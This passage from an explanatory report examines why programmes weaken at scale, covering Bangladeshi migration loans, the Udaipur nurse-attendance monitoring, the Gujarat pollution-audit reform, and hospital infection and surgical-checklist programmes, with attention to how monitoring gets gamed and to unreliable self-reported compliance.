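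The loan records add to the doubt because they show that 63% of eligible households accepted a loan, more than the 51% who remembered an offer. Either some borrowers forgot or denied the offer, or the surveyors, who chose households independently, interviewed families who were not on the officers' lists. Mitchell and colleagues could not match the survey to the loan records, so they cannot tell which explanation is right.

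Mitchell and colleagues also used the survey to estimate how much outreach each group received, on a scale where 1 is the level in the 2008 pilot. The estimate was 0.76 for always-takers who would accept a loan and 0.49 for compliers. They describe the first figure as nearly twice the second, though it is about 1.6 times as large. The highest figure, 0.84, was for households that would take the money and stay at home. Officers seem to have looked for likely borrowers, whether or not those borrowers would travel.

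The figure for compliers is weaker evidence than it appears, because the calculation assumes that they made up the same share of households in 2018 as in 2008, which was 22.4%. Under that assumption, the equations reduce to one division. Migration in the villages with loans was about 11 points above the 2008 baseline, and 11 divided by 22.4 is 0.49. The result would have been the same if officers had reached every complier but half of them no longer wanted to go. The calculation therefore shows that poor outreach could explain the lost effect, but not that it did.

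The estimates also suggest that how many households officers reached mattered more than which ones. The estimated effect was 0.49 for compliers and 0.51 for the average household, so if officers had spread the same effort at random, the effect would have been less than half a point larger. Mitchell and colleagues note this slight difference but still emphasise mistargeting. By their estimates, the larger problem in 2018 was that officers reached only about half of the households.

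### Other explanations

A large programme might send so many workers to the same places that wages fall or jobs run out. To test for this, the researchers left one village in the middle of each loan area without offers. If migrants were competing for jobs, fewer people should have left these villages. In 2018, migration from them was 2 points higher than from the distant comparison villages, a difference that could be due to chance. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the migrants did not crowd each other out.

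That average combines opposite results from the two areas. In the pilot districts, migration from the villages without offers was 13 points higher than in the comparison villages, an increase as large as in the villages with loans. In the new districts it was 9 points lower. Perhaps in the pilot districts migrants encouraged their neighbours to go too, while in the new districts they took jobs their neighbours would have had. It seems at least as likely that the branches chosen by lottery already differed from the rest by chance. A year before the 2018 season, 45% of households in the loan villages had sent a migrant, compared with 36% in the comparison villages. The analysis adjusts for this difference, but if it missed others, even the 12-point effect may be partly due to chance.

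Families in the region had also become better off, and average calorie consumption rose by nearly 25% between 2008 and 2018. To see whether fewer of them still needed a loan, Mitchell and colleagues measured how the response in 2008 varied with education, land, food consumption and household size, then predicted the effect for a population like that of 2018. They predicted 21.9 points, compared with 22.6 for 2008 using the same method, so changes in these characteristics explain almost none of the loss.

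The weather is harder to rule out as an explanation. The year 2008 was unusually dry, 2017 had severe floods, and 2018 was also wet. Mitchell and colleagues could not include rainfall in their prediction because the years were too different, though they found little relationship between rainfall and the response to the loans at scale. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* raises the possibility that the loans fail in bad years, and the 2013 trial offers some support for this.

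None of these explanations accounts for why the loans had no effect in the new districts in 2018. Households there had similar incomes and migration histories to those in the pilot districts and were about as likely to remember an offer, so weaker outreach cannot be the reason. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that early trials are often run where a programme is most likely to succeed, which would be selection into the pilot by place.

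In *No Lean Season 2017 summary of results*, Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues (2018) called the evidence for all their explanations "weak" because they had thought of them only after seeing the results. The 2023 paper has more data but is labelled "preliminary and incomplete", and it had not appeared in a journal by 2025. Delegation risk is a convincing explanation for 2017, when the loans ran out before reaching many compliers, but a plausible and unproven one for 2018.

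Bryan and colleagues recommend that managers measure outcomes instead of loans. That is difficult here because even a complete record of who travelled would not show who travelled because of the loan. Mitchell and colleagues would ideally pay officers for the additional migration in their area, but this requires a comparison group for as long as the programme runs. They also argue that such monitoring belongs in a programme's budget. Pilots usually treat evaluation as a research expense. In Bangladesh, however, the evaluators had also supervised the work, and the expansion deliberately separated them from the loan staff.

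## Monitoring nurses and auditing factories in India

Two randomised trials in India tested programmes that were themselves a form of oversight. One checked whether nurses were at their clinics, and the other whether factory chimneys emitted more dust than the law allows. These facts are much easier to establish than which borrowers in Bangladesh would have travelled without a loan, which managers there could not tell. Monitoring the nurses worked for some months and then stopped having any effect, although the programme had not grown. The factory audit reform worked for the two years that researchers ran it, and the state government then adopted part of it.

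### Nurses in Udaipur

In the Udaipur district of Rajasthan, government nurses staff small rural clinics, each serving about 3,600 people. The clinics are supposed to open six hours a day, six days a week. Surveyors who visited weekly for more than a year in 2002 and 2003 found them closed 56% of the time, and the nurse was working nearby in only 12% of those cases. About three quarters of patients' visits to health providers were to private practitioners or traditional healers, who charged more than the government clinics.

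Seva Mandir, a local charity, agreed with the government to monitor the nurses. *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Glennerster and Duflo, 2008) describes the resulting trial, which covered 100 clinics. The researchers randomly chose 33 of the 72 clinics with one nurse, and the charity monitored attendance there on Mondays, when the district required all nurses to stay at their clinics. They also chose 16 of the 28 clinics with two nurses, where the charity monitored the second nurse, who had a one-year contract, three days a week. The remaining clinics were the comparison group.

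Monitored nurses had to stamp a register three times a day with a tamper-proof time clock. Each month the charity Seva Mandir sent the records to the district's health administration, which alone could check excuses and dock pay. Nurses absent on more than half of the monitored days in a month were to lose pay for each absence, and to be suspended if this happened in a second month. Field officers also made unannounced visits to clinics in both groups to measure true attendance.

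| Share of nurses present at unannounced visits | Monitored | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One-nurse clinics, Mondays, May to October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| One-nurse clinics, Mondays, November 2006 to June 2007 | 43% | 43% |
| One-nurse clinics, Mondays, July 2007 | about 25% | about 35% |
| Two-nurse clinics, monitored days, May 2006 | over 60% | about 40% |
| Two-nurse clinics, monitored days, July 2007 | about 30% | just over 30% |

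The early figures for one-nurse clinics are less certain than they look, because visits to the comparison clinics began only in September 2006. The early gap on Mondays was 28 points after adjustment, with a standard error of 14.8. Banerjee and colleagues call this significant at the 5% level, but it falls just short. Across all days of the week, the early gain was 24 points, with a standard error of 9, so there is little doubt that attendance improved.

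The gain in attendance lasted longer in the two-nurse clinics. Across all days, it was 10 percentage points in the first six months and 13 in the next eight. But in both kinds of clinic, the effect was gone within about a year and a half of the first announcement of penalties. Researchers who stopped evaluating the one-nurse clinics after six months would have reported that monitoring doubled attendance.

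### Exempt days and broken clocks

The official records show how nurses could stay away without losing pay. In February 2006, they showed the second nurses present for a full day on about 50% of monitored days, absent on almost 20% and excused on about 17%. When attendance later fell, recorded absences did not rise, but "exempt days" and "machine problems" did.

Exempt days, when a nurse had an official reason to be elsewhere, such as a meeting or an immunisation round, counted as attendance. Her supervisors at the primary health centre had to confirm the reason. Banerjee and colleagues found an increase in surveys and other fieldwork, where nobody could check whether the nurse was working, but not in official meetings. Either the supervisors were inventing errands or they were accepting ones the nurses had invented. When the researchers asked the supervisors for their lists of exempt days,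 the supervisors refused.

A few exempt days were enough to make the penalties harmless. In a month with four Mondays, a nurse who missed two had been absent for exactly half of the monitored days, so she kept her full pay. With one exempt day, she could attend a single Monday and still keep it. With two, she did not have to attend at all.

Some nurses also avoided monitoring through broken clocks. A nurse with a broken clock did not have to stamp the register until Seva Mandir repaired or replaced the clock, which the charity could do only if she was at the clinic to meet its staff. Some of the clocks looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. In September 2007 the charity began requiring nurses to bring broken clocks to a nearby office, but by then the monitoring no longer had an effect.

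The head of the district had wanted the penalties, and the health officials probably could not refuse to introduce them, but the officials were the ones who had to face the nurses' complaints. Cancelling the scheme would have been embarrassing, since it required nurses to turn up only half the time. Granting excuses kept the nurses content and left the rules formally intact, so the head of the district had no grounds for disciplining anyone. The officials' motives are partly inferred here, but this account fits the records well. Ignorance is not a good explanation, because Seva Mandir sent the district's chief medical officer graphs showing the rise in exempt days.

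Patients did not press for enforcement either. Open clinics had, on average, fewer than one patient at a time, and patient numbers did not rise when nurses attended more. People may have given up on the clinics or not wanted the care on offer. Many suspected that the nurses were interested only in persuading women to be sterilised.

The number of clinics and nurses stayed the same throughout, so growth caused none of this. The programme lasted long enough for nurses to find its loopholes and for officials to tire of enforcing it. J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India* concludes that such systems fail quickly if supervisors have any discretion over whether and how to apply the incentives.

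### Cameras in schools and fingerprints in clinics

Seva Mandir had already used a similar system successfully in its own village schools, which each had one teacher and about 20 pupils. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Encouraging Teacher Attendance through Monitoring with Cameras in Rural India* describes a trial in which Seva Mandir gave cameras with tamper-proof date stamps to a randomly chosen half of the teachers. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. The day counted only if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and showed enough pupils.

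Teachers with cameras earned 50 rupees for each valid day, as determined by their photographs, with a guaranteed minimum of 500 rupees a month. The other teachers earned 1,000 rupees a month, then about $22, whatever their attendance. Attendance was 79% among teachers with cameras and 58% among the others. Pupils of the teachers with cameras also scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests.

The charity had also dealt better with broken equipment. A teacher whose camera failed received credit for the first day only, so teachers had nothing to gain by breaking one. Supervisors could not excuse absences by marking them as exempt days.

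The same charity did the monitoring in both places, so its competence cannot explain the difference in results. But the charity employed and paid the teachers itself, while the nurses worked for a government whose officials had to deal with the consequences of punishing them. So the comparison cannot separate the effect of a strict rule from the effect of an employer who wanted to enforce it. The two usually go together, since an employer who does not want to enforce a rule has good reason to add exceptions.

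The state government of Karnataka, in southern India, introduced fingerprint readers to record attendance at rural health centres. In a randomised trial, Iqbal Dhaliwal and Rema Hanna found that medical staff attendance rose by about 15% (*The Devil Is in the Details*, 2017). The state was reluctant to use the records to punish absentees because it feared conflict with its staff. Better records therefore helped somewhat even with weak enforcement, but less than in Seva Mandir's schools, where attendance rose by more than a third.

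### Auditors whom the factories chose and paid

Gujarat is one of India's most industrial states and has some of its most polluted rivers. In 1995 farmers went to court over factory waste in an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded in 1996 by requiring a yearly environmental audit from plants with a high potential to pollute. Private audit firms would visit each of these plants three times a year, measure its pollution, and report to the state's regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board was responsible for about 20,000 plants and could not inspect them all properly.

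Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Fighting Pollution with Data* (Pande and Datla, 2016) describes the conflict of interest this creates, in which auditors rely for work and pay on organisations that need a favourable report. An auditor who reports a violation may lose the client to a more lenient competitor. Financial auditors and credit-rating agencies face the same conflict, as do evaluators whom AI companies select and pay.

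The court had included safeguards. The board could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

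*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a trial that the researchers designed with the board. It included all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's largest cities. A lottery placed 233 of them under a new system for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the old one. The new system had four parts.

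- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund, with money raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Duflo and colleagues call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

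### What the auditors reported

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had not expected these back-checks. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne dust, but the back-checks found 59% of them above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-check readings. Auditors were apparently reporting numbers low enough to keep a plant out of trouble but not so low that they looked suspicious.

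Across eight air and water pollutants, 56% of the back-check readings at these plants were within the limit. Auditors falsely reported another 29% as within the limit. At different plants audited under the new system during the same period, the share of false readings was about 5%, or roughly 80% lower. Some cheating continued under the new system, since 39% of auditors' dust readings fell in the narrow band below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

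The new system improved reporting without requiring more honest auditors. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one.

The researchers introduced three parts of the new system together, so it is harder to tell which part mattered most. They added the bonus a year later, and the pollution levels in auditors' reports then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to those for the other plants. That suggests the bonus helped, though something else may have changed at the same time. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, for example, auditors would probably have pocketed the higher fee, and even with back-checks, plants could have looked for a lenient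 auditor if auditors had not been assigned at random.

### How the factories responded

More accurate reports are useful only if they lead to less pollution. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups, including plants that had not submitted audits. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, and almost all of the reduction was in water pollution. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the overall reduction as 28%.

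The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which polluted less but mostly remained in violation. The board's record of penalties explains this, because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

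The average also depends on a few extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. They give good reasons to believe the extreme readings were genuine, including violations already on record at those plants. So the evidence that pollution fell is reasonable, but much less precise than the very strong evidence that auditors became more truthful.

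### More inspections

The same four economists also tested the board's other main tool, its own inspections, at some of the same plants. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that the board roughly doubled the number of inspections at randomly chosen plants. The extra inspections raised compliance only slightly.

The trial required the board to assign the extra inspections at random. In its ordinary inspections, officials used what they knew to target plants they suspected of extreme pollution. The researchers estimate that these targeted visits reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. This estimate is less certain than the trial's main result because it depends on a statistical model of how plants and the regulator behave. But it fits the pattern of penalties, since extra visits to plants only slightly over the limit will seldom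 lead to serious ones.

The Gujarat inspections are a counterexample to J-PAL's blanket warning about discretion. Officials there could choose which factories to inspect, and they seem to have used that discretion to find the worst polluters. Unlike the loan officers in Bangladesh, they had no obvious reason to seek out easy cases. In Udaipur, officials could decide whether an absence counted, and they used that discretion to avoid a quarrel. Whether discretion is harmful seems to depend on what the person who has it stands to gain or lose.

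### Why the audits outlasted the nurse scheme

The trial's design is part of the answer. Back-checks gave the auditors a reason to be accurate, and nobody in the trial could excuse a false reading the way an official could excuse a nurse's absence. Plants could also no longer openly reward a lenient auditor with more work.

But independent monitoring does not fully explain the difference, because Udaipur had it too. The nurses did not choose or pay Seva Mandir, and the unannounced visits clearly showed that they were staying away from work. The scheme failed at the next step, when officials who did not want to punish anyone decided what the records meant. In Gujarat, the regulator had approached the researchers because it considered its audits useless, and it was willing to act on bad results. In the year before the trial, about 10% of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once.

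The Gujarat result may also have depended on who ran the trial. The researchers assigned the auditors, who were paid from money raised for the study. In Udaipur, researchers and the charity ran the measurement, but the ordinary administration had to carry out the penalties. The audit trial therefore shows what the system could do while highly motivated outsiders ran the parts most open to manipulation. It is much weaker evidence of how a government would run them. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only two years, and that the people doing the back-checks might eventually have begun to collude with the auditors.

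### The state-wide version

Gujarat did adopt the reform, though not all of it. 3ie helped to fund the trial, and its *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) gives the fullest account. The board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. A court had created the audits, so a court had to approve any changes, which took until 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice. The plants pay a fixed fee.

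The back-checks had still not begun in 2019. Board officials read the audit reports instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements. A former official told 3ie that the board had taken up only the suggestions that were "practicable" and left the rest for later. 3ie suspects that the board lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors had some influence. J-PAL writes that the board "integrated the tested reforms into its strategy" and does not mention the missing back-checks. 3ie's version is more credible because it is more specific and because 3ie funded the research, so it has no reason to understate the research's influence.

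A desk review can catch a missing page or an impossible number, but the false readings in the trial were plausible ones just below the limit. Random assignment prevents a plant from choosing a lenient auditor, but the plant can still pay the assigned auditor privately, and an auditor with a fixed fee can still save money by not taking measurements. Duflo and colleagues had warned that without back-checks, side payments could easily undermine higher pay.

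Nobody appears to have measured whether the state-wide version made reports more accurate or reduced pollution. The nearest thing to evidence is a review by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), of 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019. CAG's *Other important issues* (2022) found that data in the reports did not match readings from the board's inspections and continuous monitors. Only six of the 26 reports gave the total quantity of air pollution, and five of those totals were miscalculated. The reports were not public. CAG concluded that these gaps defeated "the very purpose" of the scheme.

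The evidence is thin for such a harsh verdict. CAG does not give the size or direction of the mismatches. Its sample also included power stations, refineries and cement works, while the trial covered small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile mills. The review shows that the board was not correcting obvious defects in the reports it received, but it cannot establish whether false readings were as common as before 2015.

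Judging by CAG's figures, a shortage of staff is a likely reason for the missing back-checks. Between 2008 and 2020 the number of permits in force under the main pollution laws rose from 9,251 to 30,964, but the number of samples the board analysed each year rose only from 19,567 to 24,542. Samples per permit therefore fell from about two to less than one. In 2018 the state government abolished 223 of the board's 728 posts. The trial's back-checks had covered only a couple of hundred plants, and research grants had paid for them. In a permanent system, a regulator that was already falling behind would have to provide the staff and money every year.

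Other states did not adopt the scheme. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of it but left their rules unchanged. Neither had the audit firms or the court order that Gujarat started with. The trial took place in the only Indian state that already had such a system, so its location was a source of selection bias.

The national government has since gone further. Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports that rules in force since August 2025 provide for registered auditors across India, who are assigned at random and may not audit projects in which they have a financial interest. If an auditor's findings differ from those of a government officer, the officer's report takes precedence, with the reason given in writing. An officer could use this power to correct a dishonest audit or to override an honest one.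 At the end of December 2025, the environment ministry (MoEFCC) was still choosing the agency that would certify the auditors and monitor their work.

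## Hospital safety programmes in Michigan, England and Ontario

Back-checks in Gujarat showed how many of the auditors' reports were false. Hospital safety programmes rarely have such a check, because hospitals usually count their own infections and report their own compliance. A programme against bloodstream infections and a checklist for surgical teams both had striking results in early studies. When England and Ontario introduced them almost everywhere, the reported figures were excellent, but researchers could not show that either programme had helped patients much.

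### Central lines in Michigan

A central line is a tube that doctors insert into a large vein so that its tip lies near the heart. It delivers drugs and fluids to very ill patients, but bacteria can enter the blood through it. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) cites an estimate that central lines cause 80,000 bloodstream infections and up to 28,000 deaths a year in US intensive care units.

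Their programme, Keystone, began in Michigan's intensive care units in 2004. It promoted five precautions: washing hands, using sterile clothing and drapes, cleaning the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine, avoiding the vein in the groin, and removing lines the patient no longer needs. National guidelines already recommended all five, so the task was to get doctors to take them every time. Each unit kept the supplies together on a cart and used a checklist, and staff stopped any colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency. A doctor and a nurse led the work in each unit, with coaching calls every two weeks and regular feedback on infections.

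Hospitals measure these infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where one patient with a central line for one day counts as one catheter-day. Across the 103 units that reported data, the average rate fell from 7.7 before the programme to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The estimated reduction was 66% in a statistical model that allowed for differences between hospitals.

The median infection rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, a more striking but less informative result. A typical unit had about 160 catheter-days a month, or 480 a quarter. At a rate of 1.4 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, it would average 0.67 infections a quarter, so about half of such units would report none by chance.

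The study had no comparison group. Pronovost and colleagues could not assign units at random because every team wanted to take part and choose its own starting date. Of the 103 units, 48 supplied no infection rate from before the programme, mostly because they had started immediately. The missing rates probably did not create the result, since the estimated reduction was larger, at 85%, in the 53 units with continuous data. Pronovost and colleagues argue that no similar fall occurred outside Michigan at the time, but they had not collected rates from units that did not take part.

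Keystone probably worked. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial elsewhere that randomly assigned hospitals to the programme, and infection rates in those hospitals fell faster than the general trend. But US infection rates had been falling since about 1990, so some of Keystone's 66% reduction may have been part of that decline.

### A fall that had already begun

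England's National Patient Safety Agency ran its own version, called Matching Michigan, from April 2009 to March 2011. It aimed to bring the country's average down to Michigan's 1.4. Almost every intensive care unit in England took part, and 215 of 223 submitted at least some data. The average rate in adult units fell by 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48. The programme was a success by the standard applied to Keystone, which was a comparison of rates before and after.

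The units joined in four successive groups, so the programme's evaluators could test whether it was causing the fall in infection rates. If it was, units still waiting to join should have stayed near 3.7 until their own training. Instead, each new group started at about the rate the previous group had reached after its training. Infection rates were falling just as fast in the units that had not yet joined.

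Other results suggest the same thing. The programme did not target infections that patients had picked up before they reached intensive care, but these fell in parallel with the infections it did target. The decline did not speed up after staff attended the training day on preventing infections. Units that sent staff to both training days submitted more complete data, but their infection rates were no lower.

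There were good reasons for a decline. Hospitals in England had been required to report bloodstream infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium, since 2001. The government issued instructions on central lines in 2007, and many hospitals had already switched to better disinfectants and sterile drapes. MRSA bloodstream infections roughly halved between 2008 and early 2011.

Matching Michigan may still have had an effect. Units in the later groups could read its instructions on a public website, and some may have improved early so as not to look bad when they joined. If so, the programme also improved its own comparison group, and the comparison understates its effect. Publicity might even have changed practice on other wards. The programme's contribution could be anything from nothing to a useful share of the 60%, and the data cannot narrow that range.

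It is therefore impossible to calculate how much of Keystone's effect England lost. England also had less to gain, because the average infection rate in its first group of adult units started at less than half of Michigan's. If the English units had all joined at once, as Michigan's did, the evaluators could not have compared successive groups and might well have credited the programme with the entire fall in infections.

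### Why some units changed and others did not

Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. Staff in one unit said the programme had transformed their practice. Staff in five said it had reinforced improvements they were already making, and staff in the other 11 gave it little or no credit. These categories describe what staff thought had influenced them, so one of those 11 units could still have had excellent practice and few infections.

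In the transformed unit, the first counts showed far more infections than anyone had expected. A young consultant (a senior doctor) used the shock to change how the unit worked. He had senior nurses watch doctors, including himself, insert lines, and encouraged the nurses to interrupt if they saw a mistake.

Staff in many of the 11 units believed they had already solved the problem. One consultant found almost nothing new in the programme except the advice to wear a hat. In another unit, someone crossed out the programme's name on a file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". Some of this confidence was justified, since almost two thirds of units reported no infections in any given month. But some units had not counted carefully enough to know how well they were doing, and others dismissed high rates as bad data.

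Much depended on the consultants (senior doctors). A junior doctor described inserting lines with no protection but gloves, because one consultant worked that way and would not allow anything else. Nurses could overrule junior doctors if the consultants supported them, but could do little if six out of seven consultants thought the programme was worthless.

The national programme also gave units less contact with one another than Keystone did. Keystone brought everyone together every six months for workshops of up to two days and kept them in touch by telephone between meetings. English units attended two short training events with their own group, and the organisers dropped the conference calls because few people joined them. England was faithful to Keystone in one sense, because it copied most of the components, but it did not recreate the professional community that may have made doctors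 want to use them.

Who ran the programme also mattered. A government agency led Matching Michigan, and many staff had come to see government infection targets as harsh and punitive. The organisers promised to use the data only for learning, but some participants did not believe them. One nurse said that hospital executives sent emails demanding missing figures, and that staff then went back to "just tick boxing" and lost interest in how doctors inserted the lines.

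The account of England is based on direct observation, but researchers explained Keystone's success only afterwards, and nobody had studied Michigan's units in the same way while the programme was running. Some of those units may have been as indifferent as the 11 in England. One of the paper's four authors was also Matching Michigan's senior clinical lead. If that affected the findings, it probably made them more favourable to the programme.

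### What counted as an infection

The infection rates are less reliable than they look because hospitals count infections inconsistently. *What counts?* (Dixon-Woods, 2013) explains that this mattered little while hospitals used the figures only internally, but became important once high rates could cost a hospital money and damage its reputation. Those penalties raise an obvious suspicion that staff manipulate the data.

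The observers in England found that units differed in which patients they included, how they collected the data and when they sent blood to the laboratory. *Artless rather than artful variability* (2013), a blog post about the research, emphasises that these differences were not deliberate attempts to make results look better.

Blood testing shows how much such differences could matter. In a sample of 17 units, the number of blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, ranged from 4.8 to 39.6 per 100 patient-days. Because infections are counted only if someone tests for them, a unit that tests only its sickest patients may report fewer infections than one that tests at the first sign of fever, even if just as many of its patients are infected.

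The programme did check some of the data. Outside reviewers examined the records of 177 patients with positive blood cultures and agreed with the unit's own classification in 94% of cases. This suggests that the units reported honestly, but the reviewers counted 21 central-line infections where the units had declared 17. The check also started from positive tests, so it could not find infections in untested patients, and it covered only 17 of the 45 units invited to take part.

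Keystone had asked infection-control staff from outside the intensive care units to report the figures, whereas England let each unit choose its own method, so Michigan's 1.4 and England's 1.48 do not measure quite the same thing. If a unit counts the same way every month, its trend is still informative, even though its rate cannot be fairly compared with another unit's. But if staff become stricter or more lenient about what they count once outsiders take an interest, the trend is unreliable too.

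The Health Foundation's *Lining Up* (2013), a report on the same research, advises policymakers to be cautious about attaching rewards and penalties to such figures. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, specialists from several fields began work in 2011 on a standard national system for counting infections, and its first results cover the six years from April 2017. England therefore had a national target for these infections years before it had a consistent way of measuring them.

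### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The surgical team goes through them aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the planned operation, and checks whether the patient has received antibiotics.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. It compares patients who had surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist with patients who had surgery afterwards. Each hospital took between a week and a month to introduce it, according to The Hospitalist, a news publication for hospital doctors. All eight could already give preventive antibiotics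 and monitor patients' blood oxygen, but had not done so consistently.

Deaths fell by almost half. Britain's National Health Service began a nationwide programme within weeks of publication, and the World Health Organization estimated that worldwide use could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year.

From July 2010, the health ministry in Ontario, Canada's most populous province, required hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals that had introduced a checklist between June 2008 and September 2010. For each hospital, they compared a three-month period ending three months before the checklist was introduced with one starting three months after.

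| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Size | More than 7,600 patients | 215,711 operations |
| Deaths before the checklist | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% |

The fall in deaths in Ontario could be due to chance. The estimated odds of death were 9% lower after hospitals adopted the checklist, with a 95% confidence interval from 20% lower to 3% higher. This rules out an effect in Ontario close to the original one, but not a smaller benefit. A fall of 0.06 percentage points in 106,370 operations amounts to about 64 fewer deaths in three months, which would easily justify spending a few minutes per operation on the checklist if the effect were real.

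Ontario's figures include many minor procedures, such as eye operations, in which hardly anyone dies, but this is not the main reason its results differ from those of the eight-hospital study. Among patients admitted to hospital, the death rate was 1.71% before the checklist, slightly higher than in the eight-hospital study, and fell only to 1.58% afterwards.

### Full compliance on paper

Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations between April and June 2010, and in at least 98% after that. Each hospital typically had a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, who decided whether the team had completed the checklist. The ministry then published the hospital's figure.

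Such a figure shows only that someone recorded a checklist as complete. The surgeon may not have stopped to listen, and staff may have filled in the form after the operation. Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited 17 units participating in the English infection programme and found that staff in only eight understood that they should use the central-line checklist while inserting the line, rather than as a record afterwards. Only two units consistently used it that way.

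In a Dutch hospital that made the surgical checklist compulsory, teams completed it fully in only 39% of operations, according to Urbach and colleagues. Deaths fell only among patients whose teams had completed every item. Teams are more likely to skip items in an emergency, when the patient is already in greater danger, and Urbach and colleagues think this explains much of the difference. If so, the result is weaker evidence for strict use than it seems.

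The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* takes its title from an editorial by Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, that accompanied the Ontario study. If Leape is right, the checklist may still work well when teams really use it. Deaths fell by 47% in the eight-hospital study and by about 8% in Ontario. If proper use always cut deaths by 47%, and nothing else changed in Ontario, then proper use in about 18% of operations would produce the Ontario result:

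8.5% / 46.7% = 18%

The result would also have been the same if every team in Ontario had used the checklist properly and it prevented only 8% of deaths. A hospital could comply fully and honestly but see no benefit if its teams already did everything on the list. Urbach and colleagues had no observers in the operating rooms, so they could not tell these possibilities apart. The published compliance rates could not help either, because they were almost the same at nearly every hospital. A hospital's compliance rate is most useful when someone else can check what it describes, and the same is true of the safety documents that an AI company publishes about itself.

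### Weighing the checklist studies

The checklist's effect may have shrunk less in Ontario than the table suggests, because the eight-hospital study probably overstated the original effect. That study had no comparison hospitals, so it could not separate the effect of the checklist from that of other improvements made at the same time. Staff also knew that researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful. And with about 3,800 patients in each period, the fall in deaths was only about 25 people.

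Selective publication of single-hospital studies may also have made the checklist look better than it is. After Ontario introduced it, six hospitals had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more, though chance alone would produce about two or three of each.

The Ontario study is also a before-and-after comparison, but its likely biases are different. It covered nearly every hospital that performed surgery, including those with no enthusiasm for the checklist. Surgical results tend to improve over time, which would normally make a new measure look better than it is, so a general trend is unlikely to have hidden a large benefit. The complication figures are less reliable than the death figures because they come from administrative records, which are less accurate than a review of patients' charts and much more likely to miss a complication than a death.

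Some of the people who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada objected to the study's methods and conclusions in a commentary published by Longwoods. They feared the study would do patients a disservice. Two of them had also worked on the eight-hospital study, so they had a stake in the dispute, but they also knew from experience what introducing the checklist successfully required.

The most important objection is that Ontario may have measured the results too soon. Its second measurement covered only the fourth to sixth months after each hospital introduced the checklist. A hospital can introduce a form in a day, but a junior nurse may need much longer to feel able to stop a surgeon. Urbach and colleagues got similar results with shorter and longer periods, but they did not follow hospitals for years.

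Later studies with longer follow-up found that mortality fell. In South Carolina, deaths after surgery fell in hospitals that completed a voluntary checklist programme, but not in the state's other hospitals. This comparison accounts for changes that affected the whole state, which is an advantage over both earlier studies. But hospitals chose whether to join and finish the programme, so selection could explain part of the difference.

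In Scotland, deaths among surgical patients fell faster once hospitals had begun using the checklist, with no similar change among other patients. This result does not depend on a few volunteers, and the long record shows the trend before the checklist. But Scotland introduced the checklist during a national patient-safety campaign that included other measures, so it may not account for all of the improvement.

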